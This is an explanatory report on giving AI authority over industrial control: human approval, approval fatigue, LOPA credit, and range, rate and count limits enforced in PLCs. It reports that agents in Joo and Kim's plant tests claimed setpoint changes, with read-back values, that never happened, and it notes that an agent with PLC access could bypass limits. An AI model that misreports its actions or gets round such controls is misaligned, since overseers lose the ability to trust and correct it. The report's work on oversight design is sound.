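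Two of the technical obstacles would also apply in a plant. Language-model systems took seconds to minutes to respond, which is too slow for the fastest control loops. One model named faults almost perfectly but could still give the wrong cause for them. This is a version of the gap between diagnosis and action that ADMITBench tests for.

Neubauer and colleagues excluded preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and their search ended around the start of April 2026. One person did all the classification. A building owner may well be running a more autonomous system without publishing anything about it. But the review does establish that peer-reviewed research offers no tested example of a language model given safety-critical control.

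Grid operators give AI different levels of authority. Operators in the US and elsewhere already use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. In some newer projects, AI mainly gives advice. At Southern California Edison, an electricity utility, AI agents from the company ThinkLabs looked for overloads in simulations of the network and recommended fixes such as battery storage. Recommendations and an engineering report take under 90 seconds, according to *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026), a company text in the business pages of the Los Angeles Times. The utility's usual studies take 30 to 35 days, including about six hours of an engineer's work. Any error goes into a plan, so engineers have time to find it before anyone changes the grid. But if checking each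 report takes as long as writing one used to, they lose much of the time saved.

Other work is still at the research stage. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services to test AI that would help grid operators decide how to respond to storms, wildfires and attacks. In AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, one of the lab's researchers describes the aim as augmenting human oversight. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy chose in July to fund a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. The award pays for research and does not put an agent in charge of a grid, though the project's name suggests a system that would do more than advise.

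An assessment of one plant can also miss problems on a shared grid, where an action within one company's permitted range can still cause trouble for its neighbours. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations in which they gave AI to more and more of the operators sharing a grid. Overall performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected actions of those who had it.

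### Does a person have to approve each action?

In their guidance for OT, CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also say owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They are concerned that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI rewrites control logic, they want predefined conditions under which a person steps in, such as crossing a safety threshold or getting a conflicting reading from another sensor.

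The guidance is voluntary, and "limit" is weaker than "forbid". Diana Kelley, the security chief of the vendor Noma Security, goes further in her CyberScoop article, *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, where she says the guidance treats AI "as an adviser rather than a controller". An assessor should work from the guidance itself, because one sentence of the article omits the "not" from the advice on safety decisions, though a later quotation is correct.

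Developers and users of closed-loop systems reply that people make errors too. At Yokkaichi, the AI can move two valves at once, which an operator cannot. It also does not depend on having an experienced person on every shift, and the plant's managers were worried about losing such people to retirement. Yokogawa says that ending round-the-clock manual control improves safety because it reduces the burden on operators and prevents their mistakes. A Google operator quoted by Gamble and Gao adds that AI improves over time, unlike fixed rules.

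The two sides disagree mainly about whether a person should approve each ordinary adjustment. The agencies warn most firmly about language models making safety decisions, while the deployments at Google, Yokkaichi and Fadhili used other kinds of AI to save energy or materials and kept separate safeguards.

The AI's authority over the reactor should depend on what happens if an adjustment is wrong. The AI can reasonably make small changes in closed loop to a setpoint that cannot go above 155 °C, provided that this limit is sound and the coolant ceiling leaves the controller enough cooling. Requiring approval for these changes would add delay and very little protection. Lowering the coolant ceiling needs more protection because a wrong value can trip the reactor in 10 minutes. It requires either a person's approval or a minimum that the AI cannot change. The minimum is probably better because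 it does not depend on anyone's attention.

### How advice turns into control

An AI system can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it any. Suppose the reactor's AI is advisory and recommends new values every five minutes, or 144 times in a 12-hour shift. If the operator takes two minutes to check each recommendation, checking takes up 40% of the shift. Few operators have that much time to spare, so they will either ignore the advice or enter the values without much thought.

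If operators enter the AI's recommended settings without thinking about them, the AI is effectively choosing the reactor's settings. Yokogawa deliberately used a similar arrangement at one stage of the Yokkaichi project. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the AI displayed valve settings and operators typed them into the control system. This was a test to help the team evaluate and refine the model before giving it direct control. A plant that drifts into the same arrangement is exposed to the AI's errors without that preparation.

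Good performance makes the drift more likely. During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and the production team now rates its reliability at "100%". The AI may have earned much of that confidence. But the operators were watching for mistakes when they were nervous, and people who believe a system never fails have little reason to keep watching. The design of human confirmation therefore raises the question of how well people check advice they have learned to trust.

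Copying can also become automatic, much as the archived temperature forecast came to start the feed pump. To save the operators hours of typing, an engineer might write a short script that sends the AI's recommended setpoint to the controller every five minutes. The AI then has closed-loop control, even though the plant's documents still describe it as advisory. It also lacks the permitted range, second check and return to conventional control that Google built for closed-loop control.

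Records can reveal some of this. If the values entered match the AI's recommendations to the last decimal place and arrive within seconds of them, a person or script is probably copying them. A script that uses an operator's account will look like a person in the log, which is one reason to follow the agencies' advice to give AI its own identity in the log. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since operators should accept good advice. Stronger protection comes from making the controller reject changes from any program that lacks explicit permission to write to it, and from applying the same range limits to operators' entries as to the AI's.

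Authority can also be hard to take back. Staff at Yokkaichi say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. For those two valves, however, normal operation used to mean an experienced operator adjusting them by hand. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills a plant needs when the AI fails. A site that counts on its operators to take over should therefore have them run the process by hand occasionally, even though it will use more steam on those days.

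## Making human confirmation an effective check

Human confirmation protects the plant only if the person approving a command would refuse a wrong one. An operator who has approved a thousand good proposals has to notice the first bad one, often while busy with something else. Engineers can make that more likely by giving the operator better evidence, more time and fewer requests, and they can test how often operators refuse wrong commands.

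### What the approver needs

The approver needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A thermometer that reads too low can lead the example reactor's AI to propose a lower coolant ceiling when the contents are already too hot. If the operator's screen shows the same thermometer, the proposal looks right and even a careful operator will approve it. A separately wired second thermometer would expose the error, but the AI's explanation would not because it starts from the same false reading.

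The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) applies this rule to a group of storage spheres that feed a plant. An operator who relies on a sphere's level indication may fail to switch to another sphere in time. The institute does not count that indication or its alarm as a safeguard, because they are part of the cause. Separate level sensors in the safety instrumented system may count, since they have their own alarm and leave the operator more than 60 minutes to switch.

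The approver also needs enough time to make the comparison, and the proposal must still be valid when they finish. If an operator approves a coolant ceiling that the AI calculated ten minutes earlier, the reactor could be up to 30 °C hotter than the AI assumed. Proposals should therefore expire, and the AI should recalculate them from fresh readings.

Approvers have to know the process well enough to recognise a bad proposal, and they need the authority to refuse it. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation to a manager, a tired operator will tend to approve.

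Finally, the plant must stay safe if nobody answers a confirmation request. Silence should count as refusal when the AI proposes to lower the coolant ceiling, but waiting could be more dangerous than acting when the AI proposes to raise it. Engineers therefore have to choose the default response to silence separately for each kind of change.

### Four ways to ask for approval

| Arrangement | What people judge | If nobody answers | Main weakness |
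| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | One change, just before it happens | Nothing changes | Frequent requests wear down attention |
| Approval of a plan | A series of changes and the conditions for making them | Nothing starts | The plant may change after approval |
| Two-person approval | One change, checked twice | Nothing changes | Both people may trust the same bad reading, or each other |
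| Veto within a time window | A change that will happen unless someone stops it | The change goes ahead | An absent operator counts as a consenting one |

An operator can approve a whole plan instead of approving each step separately. For the reactor, the AI might propose raising the feed rate by 2% every ten minutes for an hour, provided the temperature stays below 155 °C. The operator then makes one decision instead of six and can consider the combined effect of the increases. The controller, rather than the AI, should enforce the temperature limit and cancel the remaining increases if the temperature reaches 155 °C.

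Two-person approval adds less protection than it appears to. If each person misses a bad proposal one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. But suppose half of those misses come from something they share, such as a faulty thermometer. The chance that both miss is then about

0.05 + 0.05² ≈ 0.05

so the second person only halves the risk. The second approver should read a different instrument and decide before learning the first person's answer.

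A veto window suits changes that are safer to make than to postpone. If the AI waits one minute before raising the coolant ceiling, the reactor warms by at most 3 °C and the operator has a chance to stop an unnecessary change. If the same window were used before lowering the ceiling, a wrong value would take effect whenever the operator was away from the desk.

### The credit for an operator's response

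Process engineers already have rules for deciding when a person counts as a safeguard. In layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of its cause by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the layer fails when needed. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident sequence by itself.

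Analysts commonly assign an operator's response to an alarm a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, meaning they expect it to fail one time in ten. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), this counts as one credit. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a particular response merits this credit. According to Process Improvement Institute (2011), some companies give human responses no credit, partly because they find human error rates hard to measure.

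The credit comes with conditions. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, draws on guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, and lists these:

- No single failure may disable both the response and another protection layer.
- The operator must be able to carry out the action in the plant's current mode of operation.
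- The site must train operators, give them a troubleshooting guide, and show through drills or another accepted method that they succeed often enough.
- Auditors must check the evidence, typically after one year and then every five years.
- The time allowed for the response should be at most half the time available before it is too late. It should also exceed 5 minutes for work in the control room, or 10 minutes for work out in the plant.

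Some sites require more time for the operator to respond. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a response from the control room.

The example reactor fails even the shorter test. The operator has only 5 minutes between the alarm and the trip, and half of that is 2.5 minutes. Allowing more than 5 minutes for the response would require more than 10 minutes of warning, so the alarm would have to sound below 150 °C, the reactor's normal temperature. No usable alarm setting therefore earns the credit against the fastest heating if the operator must act before the trip. Equipment changes that kept the heating rate below 1.5 °C a minute would give the operator enough time with the existing alarm.

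Bridges also gives an operator no credit for correcting their own mistake, because the fatigue, distraction or ignorance that caused it may persist. An operator who wrongly approves a low coolant ceiling may misread the alarm that follows for the same reason. An analyst who assigned the approval and the alarm response a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 each, and combined them to get 0.01, would be treating two actions by the same person as independent.

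A site cannot assume that the usual probability of failure on demand (PFD) for operator response to alarms, 0.1, also applies to approvals. An alarm signals that something is wrong, and operators have practiced what to do next. A bad proposal looks like a good one, so the operator has no such warning. To claim a PFD of 0.1 for approvals, the site needs data on how often operators approve bad proposals.

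To show with 95% confidence that a human check fails less than one time in ten, a site needs 29 passes in a row. A check that fails one time in ten has a 0.9ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. Bridges suggests that drills may need to cover each operator and each alarm once a year. With 12 operators, that gives 12 drills a year for each alarm, so the site would need almost two and a half years of perfect results. Even then, one weak operator could go unnoticed because the results are pooled.

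### How many proposals one person can check

An operator who spends 5 minutes on each proposal can review 12 an hour. At 40 an hour, which twenty reactors would produce by sending two proposals each, every proposal gets 90 seconds. More generally, the time for each check in minutes is

t = 60u / n

where n is the number of proposals an hour and u the share of the hour that the operator can spend on them. Both results assume u = 1, so the operator does nothing else. If checking can take up only a quarter of the hour, the operator can give 5 minutes to just three proposals, and 40 proposals would get about 22 seconds each.

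Proposals also bunch together. If they arrive at random and each takes s minutes to check, the average wait before a check begins is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checking fills. With 5-minute checks and no other duties, the wait is 2.5 minutes at six proposals an hour, 7.5 minutes at nine and 27.5 minutes at eleven. During a fault the waits would probably be longer, because many proposals would arrive at once.

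Guidance on alarms gives another way to judge the load. Three publications, including the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, give an average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term, according to Chemical Engineering. That limit is based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write those publications. It matches the 12 proposals an hour only by coincidence, since an operator who spent 5 minutes on each of 12 alarms would have no time left to run the plant.

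About 150 alarms a day is likely to be acceptable, according to *Chemical Engineering*. Over short periods, the time each response takes matters more than the number of alarms. *Chemical Engineering* says operators may cope with ten simple alarms in ten minutes, but not for long. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

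ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a response, as Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* explains. An AI proposal awaiting approval also requires a response, so a site should count both against the same limit. Many sites may have no spare capacity. A study of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. That is about 14 an hour, and AI proposals would add to it.

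Risk assessments should give an overloaded operator less than the usual credit for preventing harm. A white paper published by Digital Refining says that some plants assume an unrealistic failure probability for operators, especially where alarms exceed the manageable rate. Emerson, a control-system supplier, lists example targets that a site could use as a warning. Under these targets, action is due when alarms exceed 18 an hour or the system spends more than 5% of its time in alarm flood.

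### AI advice in simulated control rooms

Experiments with a simulated formaldehyde plant provide some evidence about how people use AI advice under pressure. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. They divided the participants into four groups. The first had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had both of these and an AI adviser that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

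Each participant faced three faults. In the first two, they had to restore pressure in a methanol tank after a controller or a nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a field worker could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute exercise ended.

The AI group reacted and recovered faster than the third group in both tank scenarios. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly change the error rate in any of the three scenarios. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little support for relying on AI advice in an alarm flood.

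Prioritising the alarms seemed to help during the alarm flood. Fewer participants in the second group than in the first let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). However, the researchers ran about thirty tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without the AI on the same simulator. Its 47 participants probably overlap with those in the larger study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. People with the AI worked faster and reported a lower task load, but they scored lower on situation awareness, meaning how well they understood what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The plant's outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. The abstract claims that awareness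 improved, but the comparison between the groups does not support this.

Eye tracking offers a possible explanation, since people with the AI concentrated on its suggestions rather than the full procedures. Operators who do this may act quickly on good advice but be less able to recognise bad advice. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the experiment did not test this and could not measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

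Decision support can reduce mistakes in other settings. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. They made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide.

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions and some skipped essential steps. Others stopped using the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with the written procedures. During the alarm flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none did. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

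Experienced operators might have done better than students with an hour's training. They might also have been more willing to overrule the AI, or more set in their habits. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic test. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sought participants with substantial expertise for trials in a replica power-grid control room.

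### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber reports an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

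Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

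An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six, or about 5%. The testers caught a smaller share of these commands than of the whole set, so the two checks tended to miss the same ones. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would overstate the protection from using both checks.

The 13.6% figure should not be used as an operator's probability of failure on demand (PFD). The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. A control-room operator, by contrast, trains for a particular plant and may be in danger if it fails. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that automated checks would replace most requests for approval. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

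The conditions behind the result are more likely to carry over, because operators who approve AI proposals will also see long runs of harmless requests with a rare dangerous one. If an AI produced five bad proposals a year, an approver with a PFD of 0.1 would let through one every two years on average, while one who performed like the testers would let through more than four a year.

### Finding and repairing a weak check

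Near-total approval is the most visible warning sign, but if one proposal in 100,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.999% of them.

Review times are more informative if the site knows how long a proper check takes. If an operator needs 30 seconds to find and compare the second thermometer, they cannot have done so when they approve within four seconds. Shorter times may partly reflect growing skill, so the site should also check whether the operator opened the display that shows the second reading. Control systems can often record this already. Amazu and colleagues chose to measure response times and the number of displays opened partly because a real control room could collect both without cameras or wearable sensors.

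Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether operators catch wrong proposals. Engineers insert a wrong proposal and disconnect it from the controller, so that approving it changes nothing in the plant. Operators should know that such tests happen, but not when. If they miss three of the first ten, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 is already doubtful, because a check with that PFD would miss three or more only about 7% of the time. Engineers should avoid planting errors during a real fault, when the distraction could do harm. The results therefore reflect attention in quiet periods and may overstate how well the check works.

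A site that finds a weak check has several possible remedies, and the evidence for them varies.

- Send fewer requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports this, subject to the doubt about fast clickers.
- Ask people to approve plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They evidently give plans more thought, although they may reject many because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a danger.
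- Put an automatic check before the person. This caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test, but the errors that remained were also harder for people to catch.
- Prioritise alarms and proposals. The formaldehyde experiment gives some support for doing this with alarms.
- Practise refusals. Bridges recommends repeated drills for alarm responses, and it seems reasonable to extend them to bad AI proposals. This is professional advice, not an experimental result.
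- Make the screen harder to misuse. The accidental shutdown is a good reason to give the approve and refuse buttons different colours and positions. The apparent conflicts between the AI and the written procedures are a reason to show operators one consistent set of instructions.

Engineers could also require the operator to type in the second thermometer's reading before the approve button is enabled. Unlike a fixed delay, this would make the operator look at independent evidence. Some operators would probably learn to copy the number without thinking, though. Neither Anthropic nor the formaldehyde-plant researchers tested such a step.

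For the reactor, engineers could require the operator's approval only for proposals to lower the coolant ceiling below a chosen value. If that produced three requests in a 12-hour shift, the operator could spend five minutes on each and use only about 2% of the shift.

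## Limiting the range and speed of AI commands

A controller can check every AI command against fixed limits, regardless of how many arrive or how tired the operator is. The example reactor's controller could reject any setpoint above 158 °C without any information about why the AI chose it. These limits restrict how far and how fast a bad choice can change conditions in the plant, but they do not improve the AI's choices.

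### Range, rate, total change and number of commands

Engineers can limit the reactor's setpoint in four ways:

- A range limit fixes the lowest and highest values the AI can write, such as 140 and 158 °C.
- A rate limit fixes how fast the value can change, such as 0.5 °C a minute.
- A cumulative limit fixes how far the value can move in total, such as 4 °C from the last value an operator confirmed.
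- A count limit fixes how many commands the AI can send in a period, such as 12 an hour.

Suppose the AI writes a setpoint of 185 °C while the reactor is at 150 °C. With no limits, the contents can reach the alarm in 5 minutes and the trip in 10. A rate limit of 0.5 °C a minute makes the setpoint climb gradually. If the contents follow it, the time in minutes to reach a temperature T is

t = (T − 150) / 0.5

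which gives 30 minutes to the alarm and 60 to the trip. A range limit of 140–158 °C keeps the setpoint 7 °C below the alarm, however long the AI goes on asking for more.

The rate limit only gives the operator more time to respond, but it would extend the time between the alarm and the trip from 5 minutes to 30, which is enough to meet the timing rule for counting the alarm response as a safeguard. This assumes the cooling can hold the contents to the setpoint, which it may not be able to do at higher temperatures.

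Some systems limit the size of each change instead of the rate. The maximum rate then depends on how often the AI sends commands. With a limit of 0.5 °C per command, an AI that sends ten commands a minute could raise the setpoint by 5 °C a minute. This kind of limit therefore also needs a cap on the number of commands in a given period or a minimum wait between them.

Count limits also protect equipment that can only be on or off. Both values are always in range, but switching rapidly between them can damage a motor or breaker. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of advice for PLC programmers, suggests a timer that delays any restart after a stop.

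### The Oldsmar setpoint

In February 2021, someone raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, or lye, at a water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and the control system accepted the change. The plant adds lye to control acidity, but the new level could burn or kill people who drank the water, according to a case study by CyOTE (2025), a US programme on OT security.

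An operator noticed the change and reversed it at once. The city manager said alarms on the water's acidity would otherwise have caught the change, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). The local sheriff estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system, according to FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago could have been employee error*.

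The cause is disputed. Six days after the event, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) blamed unidentified intruders, and CyOTE's case study also treats it as an attack. In 2023, however, the former city manager called it a "non-event" that the employee who reported it had probably caused. The FBI found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). In its statement in CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, the FBI said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. WaterISAC had suggested early on that it might have been a typing error. An employee who meant to enter 111 but left the last two zeros of the old value in place would have entered 11,100.

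A range limit would have worked the same way against an intruder, a typing error or a mistaken AI. Dale Peterson's *It's Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) claims that checking the range of operators' entries would "certainly" have prevented the event. That is probably right for a value 111 times the normal one, provided an intruder could not have switched off the check. But a limit of, say, 1,000 parts per million would still have allowed ten times the normal dose. Engineers should base the limit on the harm it has to prevent rather than on what the dosing pump can deliver.

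### How model predictive control bounds its moves

Refineries and chemical plants have long used optimising software that limits its own moves. In model predictive control, the software uses a model of the process to predict the effects of several possible series of moves, and picks the series with the lowest cost. A typical version is

minimise Σ(y − r)² + λ Σ(Δu)²

subject to u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max, |Δu| ≤ Δu_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max

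where y is a predicted measurement, r its target, u the value the software writes, Δu the change in u from one step to the next, and λ the penalty on large moves. The first two constraints are a range limit and a rate limit. The software makes only the first move of the series, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

Since the limits are part of the calculation, the software can plan within them. To raise the reactor from 150 to 156 °C at 0.5 °C a minute, it would plan a 12-minute rise and adjust the feed to match. An AI without information about the limit would set the target to 156 °C immediately and might misinterpret the slow response as a fault. Engineers should therefore include the limits in the AI's inputs, but enforcement should not depend on the AI complying with them.

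The software can always satisfy the constraints on its own output, u, but it can satisfy the constraint on the temperature, y, only if its model of the reactor is right. A programming fault could also break every constraint at once. Engineers therefore commonly put separate setpoint limits in the controllers that receive the software's output, and an AI system needs the same arrangement.

### Enforcing the limits in the receiving controller

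A limit on the operator's screen or in the AI's own software can't block a command that reaches the controller by another route. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* therefore recommends repeating the check inside the PLC. It also recommends keeping values that other devices write in a separate block of memory from values that the PLC has validated.

For the reactor, the AI would write to a location called "requested setpoint". The PLC would check the request and copy an acceptable value to "active setpoint", which the temperature controller uses. The AI needs write permission only for the requested setpoint. It should have no access to the active setpoint, the limits, or the clock and counters used to enforce the rate and count limits. An agent that can reprogram the PLC could bypass these restrictions, so engineers have to restrict its access to the PLC's programming tools separately.

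A simple comparison in PLC code is also more dependable than having a language model judge the command. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested two models on 35 commands with out-of-range values. The smaller model, Mistral 7B, rejected 8 of them when given only the command and 32 when also given the permitted ranges. The larger one rejected all 35 either way, but even with the ranges it also rejected 18 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might make no mistakes on this test, but comparing a value with a limit doesn't require a language model.

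In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested a fuller set of limits on a working plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Language-model agents changed the plant's setpoints in 14 runs. Ordinary software checked every command against a list of permitted setpoints, a range, a step size, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time. It also checked whether a person had recently made a change.

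This layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one exceeded the step size. The range limit refused none. The agents weren't told which setpoint they could change or what its limits were, so the refusal rate may be higher than in normal use. But a range limit alone would probably have let through most of the commands the layer refused.

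### Whether to cut, reject or hold

When a command breaks a limit, the controller can change it to the nearest permitted value, reject it and hold the last accepted value, or switch to a preset value. The best choice depends on the output and on the direction of the error.

| Command to the reactor | Suitable response | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setpoint of 185 °C | Reject it and hold the last value | Cutting it to 158 °C would still heat the reactor because of an obvious error |
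| Setpoint of 156 °C in one jump | Move towards it at 0.5 °C a minute | The value is within range and only the speed is wrong |
| Coolant ceiling of 130% | Cut it to 100% | Holding a lower ceiling could leave the reactor short of cooling |
| Coolant ceiling of 20% | Reject it and hold the last value | The AI may have misread the temperature |
| No new command for ten minutes | Switch to preset values | The last value may no longer suit the reactor |

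The controller should check the range before the rate. If it checked only the rate, a command for 185 °C would raise the setpoint by 0.5 °C every minute.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests replacing a bad value with either a harmless default or the last correct value, and recording the event. In one example, the PLC replaces any value outside 0–100 with 0, which the paper describes as "presumably safe". For the reactor's coolant ceiling, 0 would be the most dangerous value. Engineers have to choose the default separately for each output.

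The controller should also report each refusal to the operator, because the AI's account may be wrong. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that had not happened. One agent issued no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. Repeated refusals are also a warning, and Joo and Kim ended a run after five in a row.

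### Limits that are safe separately but not together

The range of 140–158 °C looks cautious because it ends 7 °C below the alarm, but the AI also sets the feed rate and the coolant ceiling. Suppose that the reaction gives off 100 units of heat at 150 °C and normal feed. Its heat output doubles with every 10 °C and rises in proportion to the feed. Suppose also that the coolant can remove 200 units at full flow and proportionally less at lower flows. Then

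heat produced = 100 · F · 2^((T − 150)/10)

heat removable = 200 · K

where F is the feed as a fraction of normal, T the temperature in °C, and K the coolant ceiling as a fraction of full flow. Let the AI raise the feed to 110% of normal and lower the ceiling to 90%.

| Temperature | Feed | Coolant ceiling | Heat produced | Heat removable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 °C | 100% | 100% | 100 | 200 |
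| 158 °C | 100% | 100% | 174 | 200 |
| 158 °C | 110% | 100% | 192 | 200 |
| 158 °C | 100% | 90% | 174 | 180 |
| 150 °C | 110% | 90% | 110 | 180 |
| 158 °C | 110% | 90% | 192 | 180 |
| 155 °C | 110% | 90% | 156 | 180 |

Any one or two of the settings can safely be at their limits. With all three at their limits, the reactor produces 192 units of heat and can lose only 180, so it keeps heating up, and the ceiling on coolant flow prevents the controller from adding more. When the temperature has risen by one degree, the reactor produces 205 units and the surplus has more than doubled.

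Testing the limits one or two at a time would miss this. The worst case for overheating is easy to find here, because more heat, more feed and less coolant all make overheating more likely. Assessors can test the highest setpoint and feed with the lowest coolant ceiling. They need to test a different combination for the buildup of material when the reactor is too cold.

Even the safe pairs leave little margin. With full cooling, heat production overtakes cooling at 158.6 °C when feed is at 110%, and at 160 °C when feed is normal. At 110% feed, a slight overshoot of the 158 °C limit would therefore be enough to make the temperature uncontrollable. The limit is too high because it was set relative to the 165 °C alarm, but temperature control can be lost 5 °C below that.

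The same figures weaken the earlier timing calculation. With a rate limit but no range limit, the setpoint reaches 160 °C after 20 minutes. From then on, the contents can heat up by as much as 3 °C a minute, which is faster than the setpoint rises. The time between the alarm and the trip could then shrink from 30 minutes back to 5. The operator would have to cut the feed to about 70% of normal as well as open the coolant valve fully.

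Lowering the top of the range to 155 °C solves the problem in this example. At the worst combination, the reactor then produces 156 units of heat and the coolant can remove 180. Heat production does not exceed cooling until about 157 °C. The plant loses any gains the AI could have made between 155 and 158 °C.

A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions because it cannot adjust to current ones. In an example from Taukoor and colleagues, the rules allow a command to switch on a tank's heater at 40 °C but forbid it at 92 °C. A check based only on the command would either allow it at both temperatures or block it at both, and so would be wrong at one of them. A filter that evaluates the plant's whole state can avoid this error, but it depends on accurate measurements.

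### Wrong values within the limits

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) tested how much harm false signals could do without leaving their normal range. The researchers used a simplified simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. Its reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. They falsified one sensor reading at a time, always within the range the sensor could report, and the controllers responded with wrong commands.

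Whether the plant became unsafe depended on which reading was false. When the researchers held the reading for one raw material at its maximum for 30 hours, the pressure stayed below 3,000 kPa. False production readings did not make the plant unsafe either. But when they set the pressure reading to its minimum, the controller closed a valve that releases gas, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours.

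Limiting the setpoint would not have prevented that, because the setpoint was correct. If the example reactor's thermometer read 20 °C too low, a permitted setpoint of 155 °C would likewise heat the contents towards a true temperature of 175 °C. Cárdenas and colleagues note that the simulated plant has several separate control loops, none of which controls every valve. The example reactor is less protected in this respect, because a single AI system sets all three quantities.

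The experiments also give some support to holding the last value. The researchers froze readings for 20 hours in each of 20 runs, and the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. However, the process was slow and operating normally. A reactor that was already heating up might not tolerate a frozen value for even ten minutes.

Small errors that persist are harder to catch than sudden jumps. Cárdenas and colleagues compared each reading with a model's prediction and kept a running total of the differences:

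S_new = max(0, S_old + |reading − prediction| − b)

The allowance b covers ordinary prediction error, and an alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ. An attacker who wants to shift a reading by a constant amount for n steps without setting off the alarm can shift it by at most τ/n + b, so longer attacks must use smaller shifts. Attacks that began slowly and ended with a large change were the most successful at raising the pressure. The detector missed these stealthy attacks, but the plant stayed safe at the thresholds the researchers chose.

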